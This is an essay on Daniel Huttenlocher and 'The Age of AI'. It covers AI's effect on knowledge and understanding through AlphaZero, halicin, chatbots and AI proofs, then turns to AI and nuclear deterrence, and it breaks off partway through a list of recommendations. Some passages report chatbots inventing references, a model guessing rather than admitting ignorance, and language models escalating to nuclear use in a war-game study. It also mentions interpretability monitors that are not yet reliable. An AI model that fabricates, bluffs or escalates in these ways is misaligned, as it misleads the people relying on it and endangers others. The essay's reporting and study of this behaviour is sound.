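# Daniel Huttenlocher on "The Age of AI" and AI's effect on human understanding

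## Who Huttenlocher is and which texts are his

Daniel Huttenlocher is an American computer scientist and the first dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which includes most of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI research. Readers outside his field know him mostly for *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021), which he wrote with Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The three argue that artificial intelligence is changing how people come to know things and unsettling the military balance between states. Huttenlocher has since worked with MIT colleagues on how governments should regulate AI.

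### From computer vision to a deanship

Huttenlocher grew up in Chicago. His father was a neurologist who studied brain development, and his mother was a professor of cognitive psychology. He learned to program before high school, which was rare in the 1970s, took a joint degree in computer science and cognitive psychology at the University of Michigan, and finished a doctorate at MIT in 1988. Zewe (2022), in *Dan Huttenlocher ponders our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*, quotes him on how slow the field seemed then, when a graduate student in computer vision assumed that it would stay a research problem for life.

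Huttenlocher made his name in computer vision, the study of how to get a machine to make out what is in an image. One of his methods, which he developed with Pedro Felzenszwalb, treats a picture as a graph. Each pixel is a point, and lines join neighbouring pixels, each with a number for how much the two differ in colour. The program merges pixels into regions, and joins two regions when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. People still use his graph techniques more than twenty years later. A programmer can follow each step of the procedure and work out why it joined two regions, which is much harder to do with the systems he now writes about.

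He did this work at Cornell University, where he joined the faculty in 1988, while also working summers and one day a week for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Later he and his colleagues studied LiveJournal, a social network of the early 2000s, and found that a person's likelihood of joining an online community depends on how many friends are already in it and how those friends are connected to one another. He was also chief technology officer of a financial startup for a time. He became dean of computing and information science at Cornell in 2009, and in 2012 he became the founding dean of Cornell Tech, the university's technology graduate school in New York City.

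MIT hired him in 2019 to start a larger institution, the Schwarzman College of Computing. It had announced the college the previous October as a $1.1 billion commitment, including a $350 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman of the investment firm Blackstone. The college is meant to strengthen computing and AI research and to bring computing into every other discipline at MIT. Half of its fifty new faculty posts are in computer science, and the rest are shared among other departments. Its Common Ground programme supports courses that combine computing with other fields. Another programme, on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing, is meant to get researchers thinking about consequences at the start of a project.

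A group of students, faculty and alumni called the gift unethical, citing Schwarzman's ties to the Saudi crown prince and his role as an adviser to Donald Trump. They also protested against the three-day launch in February 2019, where Kissinger and Schmidt both spoke. Huttenlocher's first publication with the two men came out that summer.

### The board seats

Critics bring up Huttenlocher's seats on outside boards. He has been a director of Amazon since September 2016, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), and he chairs the board's security committee. He stood for re-election in May 2026, and Barchart reported that every nominee won a majority of the votes cast. He has also sat on the board of Corning, the glass manufacturer, since February 2015.

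Huttenlocher served on the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large grant-making charity in Chicago, from 2010 to 2022 and chaired it from 2018 to 2022, according to the foundation's *Past Board Members*. He was chair when *The Age of AI* came out and had left the board by the time he wrote on regulation.

Huttenlocher's seat on Amazon's board is the one that poses a plain conflict of interest, because he has held it for as long as he has been publishing on AI and society. Amazon develops its own AI models and rents out other companies' models through a service with more than 100,000 business customers, so rules for AI providers would apply to it. Amazon also lists co-authoring *The Age of AI* among his qualifications for the board. None of this shows that the seat has shaped his views, but readers should still know about it when they weigh his advice on how tightly to regulate such companies.

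### The texts in order

- June 2018: Kissinger (2018), in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, told readers of The Atlantic that a technological revolution was overturning the order that the Age of Reason had built. He wrote this one alone.
- August 2019: Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2019), in *The Metamorphosis*, also for The Atlantic, called the AI revolution unstoppable and urged people to think harder about adapting to it.
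- November 2021: the same three published *The Age of AI*. The paperback followed about a year later, with a foreword that touches on ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in the meantime.
- November 2021: the three also wrote an essay for The Wall Street Journal, on what happens to reason as people's main way of understanding the world if machines can think.
- February 2023: in a second Wall Street Journal essay they compared the new chatbots with the invention of the printing press.
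- November 2023: Huttenlocher, his deputy dean Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston of MIT's Washington office wrote a policy brief on how the United States should govern AI.
- April 2026: Huttenlocher spoke without co-authors at the EmTech AI conference, in MIT Technology Review's *Hallucinations, Hype, and the Realities of AI* (2026), a session of twenty-five minutes.

I have left *Genesis* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024) off this list because Huttenlocher did not co-write it, and nothing in it is evidence of what he thinks. People may expect to see it here because it covers many of the same subjects as *The Age of AI*. It was published a year after Kissinger's death. Craig Mundie is a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft.

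### Whose views are they?

As a co-author of *The Age of AI*, Huttenlocher is committed to the whole text, but joint authorship does not show whose idea any given sentence was. This makes his own contribution hard to identify, because much of the book's framework existed before he became involved.

Kissinger's interest in AI began at a conference on transatlantic affairs in about 2015. He recalled that he nearly skipped the session on AI because it was outside his usual concerns, but he stayed when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon take on international champions at Go, a board game more complex than chess. The essay that came out of this in 2018 already refers to the printing press and the Age of Reason, and expresses the worry that a world run by algorithms becomes more mysterious even as it becomes more transparent.

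Huttenlocher met Schmidt while Cornell Tech was renting space in Google's Manhattan building and waiting for its own campus. According to Zewe, the two liked to discuss AI and sometimes argued about it. Schmidt was having similar conversations with Kissinger, whom he had befriended at a conference, and eventually the three got together.

Kissinger's and Huttenlocher's contributions don't divide neatly into philosophy and computer science. In 2022 Huttenlocher defended the book's wider historical framing, arguing that most work on the ethics of computing deals with the problem of the moment and hardly anyone looks at the larger context. When the interviewer at EmTech AI asked what he would change in the book after almost five years, he answered, according to MIT's transcript, "I'd change very little," which is a strong endorsement given what had happened in the field since.

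Kissinger and Huttenlocher still differ in emphasis. Kissinger put the end of the Enlightenment in his title. Huttenlocher, speaking for himself, said that human reason matters more in the age of AI than it ever has, and that he tries to tie philosophical discussions back to experience. He repeatedly says that AI is a different form of intelligence, which can reason and speak but lacks the experience and personal stakes behind human judgment. He made much the same point in a talk to business leaders, which PYMNTS's *MIT’s Dean of Computing* summarized as four "inconvenient truths", one of them that AI and human reasoning are not the same. Because he has made this claim repeatedly with no co-author present, it can safely be attributed to him.

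So the joint texts are good evidence of what the three men were willing to publish together. The interviews, talks and policy brief are more reliable evidence of Huttenlocher's own views. The brief also has co-authors, but they are MIT colleagues, and he has direct expertise in its subject.

### Machine learning, with two light switches

Most of what the authors find new about AI comes from machine learning, which is building a system by fitting it to data, or to its own trial and error, instead of writing its rules by hand. A very small example shows why the resulting system can be hard to understand.

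Suppose a stairwell light has a switch on each of two floors and should be on when exactly one switch is up. A programmer can write that down as a rule, and anyone who opens the program will find it there.

Someone using machine learning would start with a network of adjustable numbers. Call the switches x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 when up and 0 when down. Two intermediate units, h₁ and h₂, each multiply the switch values by some numbers, add a constant, and pass on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A final unit combines the two in a similar way. That makes nine adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training consists of running the four possible switch positions through the network, measuring how wrong the answers are, and shifting every number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. The computer repeats this, perhaps thousands of times. It might finish here:

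h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
light = h₁ − 2h₂

With one switch up this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the light is on. With both up it gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the light is off. With both down everything is zero. But training from a different random start might finish here instead:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
light = h₁ + h₂

The two versions give the same answers in all four cases but differ inside. Neither contains the rule "exactly one switch". Training depended only on whether the answers were right, so it did not favor numbers that a person could understand.

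Here a patient reader can recover the rule by checking four cases, but a large language model is too big to check this way. Such a model is a machine-learning system that its developers first train to predict text, fragment by fragment, and then adjust so that it answers and acts on requests. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was current while the three were writing their book, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with nine for the stairwell light, and nobody could list every text that a user might type into it. An engineer can print out all of those numbers but can't tell from them why the model produced one sentence and not another. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, since its explanation is more text from the same process and may not match what happened inside.

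Besides training AI systems on text, developers let them play against each other or feed them raw recordings from cameras and microphones. Huttenlocher pointed out in 2026 that training relies less and less on examples of what humans do. Systems can therefore find methods that no person has used or that no person can easily follow.

### The Enlightenment and the primacy of human reason

*The Age of AI* treats the Enlightenment mainly as a settled view of where knowledge comes from, rather than as a period of the eighteenth century. In its account, people in medieval Europe understood the world as God's creation and looked to the Church to interpret it. The printing press ended that arrangement by letting the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, which was Kissinger's starting point in 2018. Reason and experiment replaced revelation. *The Metamorphosis* added the German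 philosopher Immanuel Kant, for whom what people can know depends on the structure of the human mind as well as on the reality it observes. A historian would want more detail, but this short history serves to explain the primacy of human reason, the assumption that the human mind is the instrument by which the world becomes known and that it has no rival in doing so. Huttenlocher said more bluntly at EmTech AI that until now "human reason was the only form of reason".

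In his review, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) took the book's central warning to be the challenge to that primacy. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) had already summarised the irony in Kissinger's version, that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought is now overtaking the philosophy it grew from. Kissinger's reason for saying so was that algorithms are mathematical interpretations of data and "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". The stairwell network fits that description because it gets the light right every time but contains no account of the wiring.

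## The claim that AI separates knowledge from understanding

After ChatGPT appeared, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher developed the complaint about algorithms into a full argument in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, written for The Wall Street Journal in February 2023. They claim that AI gives people knowledge without understanding, meaning that people have a correct result but don't grasp why it is correct.

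### The argument

It runs roughly as follows.

1. Enlightenment science advanced in small steps. Other people could test each step and teach it, so knowledge and understanding grew together.
2. A machine-learning system skips those steps. It takes in more text or data than any person could hold and returns an answer, and nobody, its developers included, can say exactly how it got there.
3. People who use the answer therefore know something that they do not understand.
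4. The answers arrive in seconds, in confident prose, with no visible author or motive, so people will tend to accept them. The habit could grow into a "third way of knowing", which is neither reason nor faith.

Huttenlocher held a version of the last idea before the essay came out. In an interview with Thought Economics, he said that AI was adding a new form of understanding that was neither human reasoning nor faith, though he admitted that nobody quite knew what it was. His description is hard to reconcile with the essay, which denies that AI brings understanding.

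The co-authors expect AI and human reason together to discover more than reason could alone. To counter deference, they want people to learn to question AI by probing its answers methodically and deciding how much confidence each one deserves. Teachers would train students to do this, people would continue to handle some questions, and chatbots would have to indicate what they don't know. The co-authors also raise the difficulty of questioning an answer without already knowing the right one.

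In *The New Human-Machine World*, a sympathetic reading of the essay, Roger Berkowitz (2023) took it to mean that knowledge is once more beyond human reach, as it was when it belonged to God. The co-authors invite this reading by writing that complex AI "inherently" furthers knowledge but not understanding. They have good evidence that people can't follow how a system reached a result, but they write as though this meant that people can't grasp the result even after studying it.

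The history is also too neat. Bayer sold aspirin from 1899, and pharmacologists found out how it works only in the 1970s.

### AlphaZero

Huttenlocher and his co-authors take their examples from the book and from their 2021 Wall Street Journal essay, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*. One is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, without human games to copy. Scientific American reported that it played around 60 million games against itself, then won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and drew nearly all the rest. The co-authors quote the former world champion Garry Kasparov as saying that AlphaZero shook chess "to its roots", and they take AlphaZero as evidence that AI can perceive things that people cannot.

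In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn to see those things. They looked inside AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v among those numbers. They looked for the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ for which v · z is higher in positions that show the concept than in positions that don't. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so keeping it small sets most entries to zero and leaves only those needed to represent the concept. They extended the method to plans spanning several moves. They then kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it from examples and it contained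 information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

The four grandmasters were among the strongest players in the world, with three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per round |
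|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are tiny, and the fourth gained only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero. The teaching also sometimes failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later one on the same concept. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

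The chess is more persuasive than the percentages. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, to induce Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation this weakness justifies a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster, who had missed all four puzzles on this concept, called the bishop move clever after seeing the calculations and then solved two of the four new puzzles.

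This evidence is modest, but it counts against a claim as strong as "inherently". People can learn some of what AlphaZero found. For now those people are elite players, and everyone else will have to learn it from them, much as most people learn physics from experts.

### Halicin

The 2021 essay attributes the discovery of the antibiotic halicin to the scale of AI modelling. The co-authors write that MIT researchers had AI model "millions of compounds in days" and could not have found the drug by traditional experiment. The publisher's description of *The Age of AI* adds that the AI analysed molecular properties that human scientists did not understand.

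The original study gives a different account. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) first tested in the laboratory whether 2,560 drugs and natural products, 2,335 of them distinct, stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and 120 did. They then trained a neural network on these results. The network treats a molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds. It passes information along the bonds until each part of the graph reflects its surroundings, then condenses the graph into a list of numbers and predicts whether the molecule will inhibit growth.

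They ran the model on a library of 6,111 molecules that other researchers had investigated as treatments for human diseases. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 top-scoring molecules they tested stopped the bacteria, compared with two of the 63 lowest-scoring ones. Halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, ranked only 89th. The researchers picked it from the 51 because it looked unlike the molecules in the training data and had low predicted toxicity. It later cleared infections in mice that standard antibiotics could not.

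The search through millions of molecules came after the one that found halicin. It covered 107 million molecules from a different database and took four days. The researchers tested 23 of them and found eight that worked, none of which was halicin. So the co-authors credited the discovery to the wrong search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a later review, makes the same mistake. The error matters because the search that found halicin covered only 6,111 molecules, and a team that had just tested 2,560 could have tested those too. AI made finding halicin cheaper. The co-authors explain "prohibitively expensive" as "impossible", but that fits only the larger search.

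Researchers also found an explanation for how halicin works. The model had predicted only that the drug would stop bacteria from growing, not how. The researchers first tried to breed resistant bacteria, hoping that the mutations would reveal the mechanism, but got none in thirty days. They then measured how the drug changed gene activity in *E. coli*. The pattern suggested that halicin was destroying the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to survive. If so, the drug should be weaker in less acidic surroundings, and it was. A fluorescent dye that responds to the membrane's voltage also dimmed, as expected. These experiments are the step-by-step science that AI is supposed to bypass, and they were reported in the same paper as the model's prediction.

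That left the question of why the model scored any given molecule highly. Wong and colleagues addressed it in a later antibiotic search, which Nature summarised in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023). They applied a network of the same general kind to more than 12 million compounds and identified the substructures, or pieces of a molecule, behind its predictions. Chemists can look for other molecules that contain these pieces and test them. The search led to a new class of antibiotics that worked in the laboratory and in living animals against bacteria including *Staphylococcus aureus*. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong reported strong evidence that the compounds kill bacteria by a mechanism similar to halicin's. Nobody can fully explain how the network works internally, but chemists can use the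 partial explanation that the substructures provide.

### GPT-3 and its successors

GPT-3 is the example that fits the argument least well. The 2021 essay says it meets Alan Turing's standard of behaviour indistinguishable from a human being's, but cites no test. Turing had in mind a live interrogation in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, so producing convincing paragraphs is not enough to pass.

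The bigger problem is that convincing paragraphs may be false. AlphaZero's moves win games and halicin kills bacteria, so both give people knowledge in the co-authors' sense. In 2023 the co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the chatbot had made up the other five, so a reader who trusts that list has gained no knowledge.

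In *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a collective reply by philosophers and education scholars, Peters argued that when scientists use ChatGPT, testing and justification can begin only after it has given an answer. That is true, but scientists have always been free to get ideas from anywhere as long as they test them afterwards. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake. The new difficulty is that a chatbot can produce answers much faster than anyone can check them.

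It would help if chatbots admitted when they don't know something, as the co-authors asked, but developers have met that request very unevenly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to the firm's "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026).

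Interpretability research, the study of which features inside a network influence its output, has made only partial progress on language models. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The co-authors predicted that the mystery would last indefinitely. Almost four years later, the process as a whole is still a mystery, though some parts of it no longer are.

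### Proofs that nobody has digested

The best evidence for the co-authors' claim comes from mathematics, which they mentioned only in passing. In 2026 AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures, often with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to hard optimization problems. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof introduces a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026). With a formal proof in Lean, mathematicians can know that the conjecture is true before any of them understands the construction.

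This is almost exactly what the essay describes as knowledge without understanding, and many mathematicians regard it as a loss. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems. But they object that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding.

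The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but to address this problem, every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Huttenlocher and his co-authors would presumably approve, since the rule allows AI but requires a person who can answer for the result.

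Their claim about justification is weaker. They wrote that the truth of generative AI will need "entirely different methods" of justification and may never be as absolute as that of Enlightenment science. But a formal proof relies on the oldest method in mathematics, checking the argument line by line, and its conclusion is more certain than that of any experiment, no matter who or what wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

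The co-authors describe the steps of Enlightenment science as testable and teachable, as if the two always went together. Every step of a Lean proof is testable, but nobody may be able to teach the proof until someone works out its idea. Sometimes people do this quickly. OpenAI published a faster way of multiplying matrices in October 2026, and outside researchers re-proved it within weeks, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) noted in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2".

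Few other fields have a tool like Lean for checking results. A new drug needs years of trials, and no program can certify political advice. The co-authors' call to question AI matters most in those fields, where it is also hardest to follow.

### What the critics said

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, reviewing the book for The American Prospect (2021), thought the mystery was itself a distraction. In their account, the algorithms behind the AI boom were decades old. The new factor, since about 2010, was the enormous amount of data and computing power gathered by a few companies, such as Amazon, Facebook and Google. Presenting the result as a superhuman entity whose arrival is inevitable, they argued, draws attention away from the people who build it, profit from it and could decide otherwise. They also pointed out that most of the book's examples came from Google, Schmidt's old company.

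This is a serious objection, and the essays answer only part of it. In 2023 the co-authors warned that commercial motives would crowd out long-range thinking and that a few institutions would control the largest models. But they treat this concentration as a result of AI and hardly consider it as a reason the public knows so little about AI. Ownership can't explain all of the opacity, though. A university-led team trained the first halicin model on 2,335 molecules, and full disclosure by Google would not have made the numbers inside it any easier to read. The reviewers' doubts about AI's progress have also held up poorly, since they put "advances" in scare quotes five years before the proofs of 2026.

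"Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope," a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, accuses the book's co-authors of abandoning the Enlightenment they claim to value. The reviewer argues that Galileo's telescope challenged an established order and advanced human knowledge, while an opaque AI system does the reverse because people must accept its predictions on the word of those who run it. Kant, whom the book invokes, urged people to have the courage to use their own understanding and distrusted guardians who judge for others. Yet in the reviewer's reading, the book would have people accept, without explanation, an AI's decision to refuse them credit or a job interview.

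The charge that the co-authors welcome submission to AI does not fit their essays. In their 2021 Wall Street Journal essay they reject both deferring to AI and resisting it, and in their 2023 essay for the same newspaper they ask whether people can learn "to challenge rather than obey". Huttenlocher told Thought Economics that AI could become "another type of God", an oracle, and that this must not happen. He wanted people to audit AI systems, as they already audit one another. Still, learning to question AI is of little use to someone whose loan application has just failed, because the applicant has only a letter and no equivalent of the laboratory in which Stokes and colleagues could find out why halicin worked.

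The reviewer also accuses the book of technological determinism, and is mostly right. The co-authors call the advance of AI inevitable and treat only its destination as undecided. The reviewer quotes the book's prediction that people will "remain unaware" of what machine-learning systems learn. The chess and antibiotic studies suggest that this depends partly on whether anyone investigates what the systems have learned.

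A reply in The New Republic to the 2023 essay argued that there was no revolution to explain. The writer said that ChatGPT produces a pastiche of human writing, has no ideas, and does little that search engines had not done for decades, and that talk of a new epoch rested on leaps nobody had yet seen. This was a fair comment on the evidence of early 2023, and the invented references support it. The co-authors had also conceded that the model cannot understand in the human sense. But the writer saw no evidence that such programs would ever amount to much more than a fun tool, while the co-authors thought breakthroughs on traditional scientific problems had become probable. The co-authors were right, because a completely new construction that settles the Unique Games Conjecture is hard to describe as pastiche.

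### The quantum passage

The New Republic's writer had a much stronger case for calling one part of the essay "insane". The co-authors state that, according to quantum theory, observation creates reality and nothing can be said to exist before measurement. They reason that if a machine's observations count too, AI will make reality evolve faster because it observes at superhuman speed.

This is bad physics. Physicists disagree about what happens in a measurement, and in several interpretations of quantum theory, observation doesn't create anything. Even on the textbook account, a particle exists before anyone measures it, though it may lack a definite value for some property, such as its position. Measurement also doesn't require intelligence, since a Geiger counter can do it, and a model doesn't perform more quantum measurements by processing text or images faster. Huttenlocher put his name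 to the passage, but the argument about knowledge and understanding doesn't depend on it.

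## AI, nuclear deterrence and international stability

The security chapter of *The Age of AI* is about dangers of the kind a government would face if its AI reported incoming missiles. The government would have minutes to decide whether to believe the report, and couldn't test it the way researchers could test halicin on infected mice. In *Machines Don't Blink*, an excerpt Newsweek ran when the book came out, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) conclude that people remain essential to planning and fighting wars. Their reasons come largely from the Cold War.

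### What deterrence relied on

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It worked between the United States and the Soviet Union partly because each could see the threat it faced. Missile silos and bomber bases are hard to hide from satellites, so each side could count the other's weapons and check that the other was following arms control treaties. A missile's path also shows where it came from, and one launched from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, which gave leaders a little time to think.

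In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a Noema essay on the book, Gardels credits this transparency and constant contact between leaders for the rough balance that prevented war. The rivals also had an interest in each other's weapons being secure. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) gives the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using American nuclear weapons without the president's authorization. Once the United States had these locks, it wanted the Soviet Union to have them too.

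The co-authors think cyber weapons and AI weaken deterrence and disarmament. A cyber weapon is usually a program that exploits a software flaw. A state can't display it like a missile, because the rival would repair the flaw, so states don't know how many such weapons their rivals have. Attackers can also hide who they are by working through computers in other countries. AI makes counting even harder, because an inspector could count every machine in a data centre without learning what the software can do. AI also acts faster than people can follow, which tempts governments to let it respond by itself. According to Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, the co-authors think deterrence and disarmament both need a predictable rival, and an AI-equipped rival is hard to predict.

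Their point about attribution needs qualifying. Investigators can often work out who carried out a cyberattack, but not within half an hour. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures less than a month after it came to light.

The co-authors also argue that AI is the first technology to be dual-use (useful to both civilians and armies), easily spread and potentially very destructive. Nuclear technology can power a city or destroy one, but it spreads slowly because enriching uranium takes a large plant that governments can watch. Rifles spread easily but can't destroy a city. AI is software, so anyone who has a copy of a finished model can make another, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can restrict.

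The co-authors distinguish between weapons that AI assists and weapons that choose targets themselves. A system that helps a pilot aim leaves the decision with the pilot, whereas an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a further order. They accept AI-assisted weapons but want to restrain autonomous ones. New Oxford Review's *Peace, They Rarely Say* quotes a later passage in which Kissinger, speaking for himself, warned that autonomous weapons already exist. The distinction is less clear in practice than in the book, because an officer who approves one of an AI's targets every few seconds is barely choosing them.

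### Two rivals and one alarm

A made-up crisis shows where the pressure to strike first comes from. Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a dispute over an island, and each has an AI system that combines satellite and radar data into a warning. A's system detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1% of the time. On a quiet day A's leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. If the alarm goes off, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

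(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

At 9%, they wait. But in the middle of the dispute they might already put the chance at 1 in 10, and then the same alarm from the same system means something else:

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

Whether a 92% probability of attack is enough to justify firing depends on what A loses by waiting. If p is the probability of an attack, S is the harm A avoids by firing before B's missiles destroy its own, and C is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, firing looks better when pS > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + S). If A keeps its missiles in silos that B can hit, S might be a quarter of C. The threshold is then 80%, so firing looks better at 92%. If A has submarines that B can't find, it can retaliate later, and S might be a hundredth of C. The threshold then rises to 99%, so waiting looks better. *Artificial Intelligence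 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues more generally that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on each side's ability to strike back after an attack.

A simple radar could have caused the trouble described so far, but AI adds a feedback loop that neither side can inspect. When A puts its missile crews on alert as a precaution, B's system counts this as a sign of attack, and B goes on alert too. A's system then counts B's alert as a sign of attack. Because A doesn't know how B's system weighs such moves, it has to allow that B may be close to its own threshold for attacking, which is one more reason to expect an attack. A's leaders also can't rely on their own system's explanation of why it raised the alarm.

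Hidden submarines relieve this pressure, and so does having time to check the warning. If A can wait for a second sensor with the same error rates, and it detects nothing, the probability falls from 92% back to 10%. This works only if the sensors make their mistakes independently, so a second AI system trained on the same data would help much less. A phone call to B would also help, if A has reason to believe the answer.

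In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* discusses this and two other cases in which people showed better judgment than the doctrine of the day. It also cautions that people won't always show restraint.

### Language models in a nuclear war game

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

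On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The players moved simultaneously. They had 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them. Occasionally the program swapped a player's action for a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the rival was in roughly the same position as B when A's crews go on alert.

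Payne reports percentages, but each model took only 14 sides, so the counts are more informative.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through the accident rule after it had already chosen an extreme step. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

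GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with deadlines. It won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a time limit. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which tops out at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. This seems to only loosely support the co-authors' concern about decision time. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The deadlines also made a losing position final, which is different from having too few minutes to check an alarm.

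The study is also limited by its small sample of twenty-one games, and stronger models have replaced the three models it tested. Those models played heads of state, but AI is more likely to serve as an adviser. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. Still, the results should worry anyone who expects a polite chatbot to give cautious advice in a crisis.

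That matters less if armed forces keep AI away from nuclear decisions. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that they are doing so, because they buy AI to save money, time and staff, and don't feel those pressures when it comes to nuclear war. Schmidt told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that he was fairly relaxed about existing systems. He thought their old floppy disks made them hard to hack, though modernization would change that. (The US Air Force had retired its best-known floppy disks in 2019.) He was more alarmed that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". I think his argument is stronger, because an AI system that only helps to interpret warnings can make a president more likely to launch, even if it doesn't control any missiles.

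### Six recommendations and their record

The co-authors make six recommendations, and governments have acted on them unevenly.

1. Leaders of rival nations should talk regularly, and Washington and its allies should organize around the interests and values they share. The United States and China have made a start on talking. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither has any means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely.

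2. Governments should give new attention to the unsolved problems of nuclear strategy. They have paid attention, but mostly by arming. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal.

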